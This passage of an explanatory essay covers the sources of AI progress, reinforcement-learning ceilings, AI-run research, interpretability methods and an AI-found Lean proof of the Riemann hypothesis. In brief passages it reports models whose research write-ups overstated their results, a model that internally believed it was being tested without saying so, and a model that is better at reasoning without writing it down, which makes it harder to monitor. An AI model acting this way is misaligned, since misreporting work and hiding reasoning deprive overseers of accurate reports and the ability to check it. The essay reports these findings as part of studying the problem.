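| Newer activation function, which shapes each layer's output | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the size of adjustments | Under 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. When the researchers replaced four parts at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, although the individual results predicted a 3.55-fold loss. Similarly, the modern model had a 7.9-fold advantage over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would probably work worse there than in the Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine contributed.

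Other studies suggest further gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3-fold from better data, and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even if all these gains multiplied fully, the total would be about 76-fold, or 1/290 of the earlier estimate.

Scale explains much of the difference. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to carry everything it needs in a running summary. A Transformer, the design behind modern language models, can compare each token directly with earlier ones. Gundlach and his co-authors trained both types at a range of sizes and fitted

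L − 1.9 = a × C^(−s)

where C is training compute, a is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the floor. The exponent s was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Its advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of about 4.4. Extended to the training budgets of 2017, the fitted lines give about 77-fold.

The second change that depends on scale is in the balance between parameters and text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their rule recommends 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law recommends about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla law, the first model would have a loss of 2.22 and the second 2.12. The older rule would need 3.7 times the compute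 to reach the lower loss, and the gap grows with the budget. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments.

At 2023 budgets, the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues looks like this:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
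| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which better data and other untested improvements might explain.

The key figures are extrapolations. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times larger than the experimental budgets. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, even if the lines still match the experimental results at 10^16 operations. LSTMs might also have done better with as much tuning as Transformers have received. However, the two scale-dependent changes remained the largest part of the gain in all of these variations.

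### Why "compute or algorithms" is partly a false choice

If these results are roughly right, how much the Transformer contributed depends on the budget. A university group training small models gained perhaps tenfold from it, while a large company gained by a factor of hundreds. The company's extra gain required both the new design and the money to use it, like the 200 points in the invented game ratings that appeared only when a new program ran on a new machine.

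Growing compute budgets can also make a single invention look like steady progress. After the Transformer appeared, the compute used for notable models grew about 4-fold a year. As a result, a Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design seems to become about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, although the design stays the same. It is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the annual rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

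This is a problem for the calculation that divided 0.55 points a year between compute and methods, because it assumed that better methods help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test that assumption. The dependence of methods on scale also means that a slowdown in spending could slow algorithmic progress, because developers would no longer reach the scales at which their methods produce gains.

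### Reinforcement learning has ceilings

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time studying how the results depend on compute. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

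R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches as compute grows. (This A is unrelated to the one in the loss formula.) C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value for their best method, the model has made 10% of the possible gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Compute beyond that can add only the last 1%, unless something raises A.

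The software that writes answers and the software that trains the model rounded numbers slightly differently. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

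Other changes mostly affected speed. For example, letting the model keep writing new answers during training reduced idle time but hardly changed the ceiling. The line between changes that affect speed and changes that affect the ceiling isn't always clear. Once the researchers had combined their best choices, undoing any one of them, including the arithmetic fix, made little difference to the smaller model's ceiling.

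The curve, when fitted to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, closely predicted the results at 100,000 hours. But the curve's shape is not settled. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a logarithmic curve can also fit such data, because the plateau appears only late in training. They also found that predictions were more reliable for some training problems and test subjects than for others.

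They also asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it has. Suppose a model solves problem X in 10% of attempts and problem Y in 1%. After training, it solves X 90% of the time and Y never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only X.

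Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in mathematics. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Across 240 questions, the trained model used fewer different approaches per question than the original (an average of 2.66, compared with 3.24). About 13% of its answers still used an approach that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model, though such approaches may have been rare before training rather than absent.

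Developers have increased reinforcement learning compute very quickly, partly because they started from a low level. DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero as for pretraining, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1. Two more tenfold increases from DeepSeek's level would bring reinforcement learning to almost four times the compute of pretraining. After that, it could grow only about as fast as total compute budgets.

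### Six abilities and what improved them

Factual recall depends heavily on scale and data. A model cannot work out an obscure person's birthday by thinking longer, so it must either have learned the date in training or be able to look it up. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, it reported that the model correctly answered about 62% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The smaller GPT-4o answered 38% correctly, and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, answered 15%. However, o3-mini scores higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, at 2.29 compared with 2.09. Training o3-mini to reason made up for its small size on most tests, but not on SimpleQA.

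Language models became better at reasoning through a new training method and more test-time compute. Reinforcement learning taught them to write long chains of intermediate steps, which made extra computing time useful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has estimated that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although each answer takes more compute to produce.

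The change is visible in the capability scale. Ho and colleagues find that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year, a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Their method for finding such breaks is unreliable, though, and gave false alarms 38% of the time in simulated data.

In forecasting, the best AI systems have nearly caught up with professionals. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the lead had been about 20 points. The contest does not show how much of the bots' gain came from newer models and how much from better programs built around them. More compute will also help less as forecasters approach the limit set by events that nobody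 could foresee.

Admitting ignorance seems to depend mostly on training. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. It published these rates in October and November 2026:

| Model | Share of unknown answers that it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
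| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Among these powerful models, the most capable are not the ones that guess least. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the company's general index, but its guessing rate was almost three times as high. The rate covers only questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions.

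Scoring rules could produce such differences. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses none, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. A developer can therefore discourage guessing by changing the reward, without a larger model. The companies have not published enough about their training to show whether this explains the table.

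Scale alone has not made models reliably resistant to adversarial inputs, which are designed to make them misbehave. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless developers had trained them to resist. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn from this training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that letting OpenAI's reasoning models think longer made many attacks less successful, with important exceptions. Similarly, in Go, search and special training both protected KataGo, but neither removed its weakness.

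Learning from a few examples originally came with scale. In 2020, GPT-3's developers found that larger models made better use of examples in the prompt, even though nobody had trained them specifically to do so. Learning from experience over a long task appeared later. Epoch AI has models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times and measures whether they improve. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially. These models differ from their predecessors in many ways, so we can't tell from this result whether scale or training was responsible.

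### Can compute buy the missing ideas?

Companies might use compute to find new methods by running AI systems as researchers, and some of this is already happening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

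OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how uneven these abilities are. The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of the agents' help a day.

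Inventing a method is a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to improve on a standard training technique. It compared their results with a recent method, invented by humans and never seen by the models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated their results. The experiment covered only one invention and a small number of models, so a different problem might have given a better result.

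Other tests also show a gap between completing research tasks and conducting research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

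AI systems do better when a computer can score each attempt. One public contest challenges people to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits people with the contest's deeper ideas, including Muon, a new way of adjusting the model's parameters that cut training time by 21%. Contributors used AI to help with four recent improvements. In a separate project, an AI system made one of AlphaFold's calculations more than 15% faster than the best human version, mostly by executing a familiar strategy better.

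These limits may not last long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. The success rate of OpenAI's models on tasks that take a few hours doubled in seven months.

Even a good automated researcher would need compute to test its ideas. Barnett estimated how much compute the original researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in two leading open models. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight graphics processors, about 1/300 of the 2023 training budget used by Gundlach and colleagues. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real total was higher. The compute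 used per innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Finding an idea can therefore take little compute even if its full benefit appears only at large scale. A researcher with a small budget could have invented the Transformer, but could not have confirmed that its benefit would eventually reach a factor of hundreds. Some methods might look worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones, as larger batches did in reinforcement learning. An AI system that proposes thousands of ideas would still need large experiments to identify such methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other development work.

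Cunningham and his co-authors also asked whether AI could speed up its own improvement without more compute or people. Suppose a new method makes training 10% more efficient. By their rough estimates, this adds about 0.6 points to Epoch AI's capability index, and each point makes AI research about 9% more productive. Research productivity therefore rises by about 5.6%, less than the original 10%, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. For the process to sustain itself, each point would have to raise productivity by about 15%.

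The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. It has been rising, but it could fall if AI researchers had to wait for computers to run their experiments. Economists have tried to measure how well more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but the results so far are inconclusive.

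## Prediction and proof without explanation

AI systems that do research may produce correct results without giving people an explanation they can check and apply to untried changes.

The history of astronomy shows the difference between predicting and explaining. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers situations nobody has observed. If the Sun suddenly lost two-thirds of its mass, Newton's law implies that Earth would fly out of the solar system, while an ellipse fitted to Earth's past positions would keep predicting the same orbit.

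### A network that predicted orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits accurately would also learn Newton's law. The researchers used the law to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems outside its training data.

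They then gave the network further training on a new task, predicting the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, that force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers ran software that searches for a formula matching the network's answers. On five different samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the second mass. The same software found the correct law when it analyzed a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

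The formulas probably mean little, because the software returns its best match even when the answers follow no simple rule. But a broader test gave a similar result. Vafa and his co-authors trained the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for nearly identical ones.

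They found the same weakness in the board game Othello. A Transformer trained on 20 million games almost always chose legal moves. On new tasks, a network that keeps track of the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, the trained Transformer scored 0.703 and one with no earlier training scored 0.708. Other network designs did benefit from the earlier training. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often misplaced pieces in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so they had learned enough about the board for their original task.

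### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got much closer to Newton's law by changing the assumptions built into the network. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbors. More data helps with this, but using fewer bins can help too. In a simplified test, the fitted results imply that using an eighth as many bins improves the network's map of space as much as using 11 times more data would.

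Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors. Its predictions improved, but it still seemed to fit ellipses. It learned forces only when they let it see just the two latest positions. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's motion follows

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

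The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. To do better, the network has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead.

The table shows how accurately a simple linear formula could read each quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
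|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions learned Kepler's ellipses. It made better long-range predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen it.

This is still far from a machine discovering gravity. The researchers already knew that two positions were enough and that they should look for a force. Every sun in their data had the same gravitational strength, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

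One objection to both studies is that their tests could miss a law the network contains. Vafa's team tested what the network did after further training, and a network might contain a law but fail to use it on a new task. The linear formula used by Liu's team would miss a law stored in a more complicated way. It could also detect a quantity that the network doesn't use. The formula partly recovered force even from the network that seemed to fit ellipses.

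The experiments therefore don't rule out that the original network contained some trace of Newton's law. But people can't check the law as an explanation until they can extract it, and any such trace did not help the network with new problems.

### Looking inside neural networks

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. They have often started with single neurons, each of which uses the numbers it receives to calculate one number, called its activation. If larger networks organized their knowledge more clearly, more compute would make this work easier.

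In 2023, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested that idea on nine vision models. They showed people some images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked them to predict which of two new images would activate it more. People did no better on models that were larger or had trained on more data. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

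One common explanation for the difficulty was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. One neuron in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network to separate the concepts.

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version were. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly understandable. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate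 neurons for specific cars. Like the 2023 study, this suggests that size alone does not make a network easier to interpret, but it also suggests that better design can.

Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one and extended it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and finally the phrase "do it yourself."

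Cammarata calls these percentages preliminary and says they depend on what counts as one job. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' private designs, though some of the work probably carries over. Knowing each neuron's job also does not explain how millions of them together produce an answer, just as a complete record of a microprocessor's transistors did not explain how the chip ran *Donkey Kong*.

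The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

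Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do the translation. They start with two copies of the language model they want to study:

1. The first copy takes a list of activations from the original model and describes it in words.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
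3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description that leaves out something important makes the activations harder to reconstruct. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's activations reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported the finding.

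But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the two copies could in principle use words in a way that works for them but misleads people. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Other interpretability methods can also produce convincing but meaningless results. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. With 50,000 comparisons and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 50 will look meaningful by chance. Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods can likewise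 give plausible explanations of untrained networks with random parameters.

Progress in AI can also make models harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. People who read only its written reasoning will therefore miss more of how it reached an answer.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

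In mathematics, a result can be certain and still unexplained. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every counterexample would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then helped show that any counterexample containing one of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller counterexample, so no smallest counterexample can exist.

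Many mathematicians disliked the proof. In a 1994 essay, William Thurston argued that few of them doubted the theorem. They wanted to understand why it was true, which they could not learn from a long list of computer checks.

The AI proofs of late 2026 have made this a much larger issue. Many come with a version in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so people can be sure of a result before anyone has read its proof.

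### Algorithms found by AI

A better algorithm can be useful even to people who don't understand it. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies, is one of the most widely used calculations in computing. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for computing it and for multiplying whole numbers, both in slightly fewer than n log n steps. In November OpenAI reduced the number of steps for the Fourier transform to about n√(log n), according to Andreas Maier's December account. The table compares the methods, ignoring constant factors and using logarithms to base 2.

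| Method | Steps for n points | Steps for a million points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | n² | 1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform | n log n | 20 million |
| New method | n√(log n) | 4.5 million |

If the constant factors were equal, the new method's compute-equivalent gain would be about 4.5 for a million points. But its constant factor could be so large that the method is slower at every size people use. OpenAI also proved that no method that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants can be faster by more than a constant factor, so more compute cannot lead to a fundamentally faster method of that kind.

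Results like this blur the distinction between buying compute and having new ideas, because running an AI system can produce an algorithm that lets everyone's existing computers do more. The AI system that sped up part of AlphaFold has already done this on a small scale.

OpenAI also found a new algorithm for linear programming, which looks for the best outcome under a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its supplies. Earlier efficient methods could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers had more digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so the bound on its number of steps depends only on how many variables and limits there are. This answers a famous theoretical question, but the algorithm is not necessarily faster than the methods people already use.

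A related result concerns the simplex method, a standard way to solve these problems. The limits define a many-sided shape, and the best solution is at one of its corners. The method moves along the edges from corner to corner. On a cube, any two corners are at most three edges apart. A 100-dimensional cube has about 10^30 corners, but any two are at most 100 edges apart.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture said that for any such shape, the longest necessary trip grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI proved it false in November. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) writes that he led a public project in 2010 to settle the question, and he is delighted with the result. A colleague is planning an online seminar to study it and the other advances in linear programming.

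The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts drew a conclusion about the simplex method from the result without reading the proof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts (2026) explains that she believes the result because Lean has checked it. The result means that a simplex method that visits only exact corners cannot always be efficient. Practical programs often change the limits slightly, and she and her colleagues had already proved that versions that do this are efficient. Together, the two results prove that these small changes speed up the method.

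Huiberts could draw this conclusion because she already understood the field. She also thinks the practical effect is small, partly because real programs don't follow the simple corner-to-corner model. According to an answer she got from an AI system, the smallest counterexample in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits.

### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

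The Riemann hypothesis describes how closely prime numbers follow their expected distribution. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates this number, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

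The software checks took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions.

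But at first the proof gave mathematicians almost no insight. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Some of the difficulty was unnecessary, as Alpöge thought most of the proof could be cut. He had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as 60,000 pages.

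People quickly began to simplify it, again with AI. Within ten days, according to McBurnett:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to about 300,000 lines.
- Michael Rubinstein had directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter proof.
- Jimmie Adriazola had produced a 73-page account with Claude that identifies the steps it still takes on trust.
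- The company Axiom had extended the method to related problems, although its results still depend on three published theorems.

Axiom's work is a good sign, because applying a method to a new problem takes more than checking that the original proof is correct. But the work does not show how much of the method any person understands.

The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that his field should give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it well. He calls AI's record at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed," because AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones. Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the problem. A shorter proof could help them find those concepts, but only if they can see which steps matter.

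### Is a reliable answer enough?

For many purposes, people don't need an explanation. Sailors can use an accurate storm forecast without knowing how the network produced it, and biologists can use a structure from AlphaFold without knowing how the protein folds. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is useful in the same way. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis was true. All of these results are now established, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

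In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) object that a proof should contain ideas that people can understand and share. A reader can then check the argument, at least in principle, instead of trusting someone else.

Mathematicians already take a great deal on trust. The classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, takes up more than 10,000 pages, and few people could check it all. A readable human proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Alessandro Masullo announced a 940-page one written without AI. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also found that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it circular. A machine check is a more reliable test of whether a theorem is true than a readable argument.

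Going without an explanation is riskier for predictions than for proofs. A theorem holds even in the cases it covers that nobody has examined, whereas a network's past accuracy is good evidence only for cases similar to its tests. KataGo beat the best professionals but lost to opponents who used an unfamiliar strategy, and the orbit network failed when researchers used it to predict force instead of position. Drug developers have this problem whenever they use a model to predict the effects of a treatment unlike any in its data. If they know why the model's predictions work, they have some basis for judging whether the next one will.
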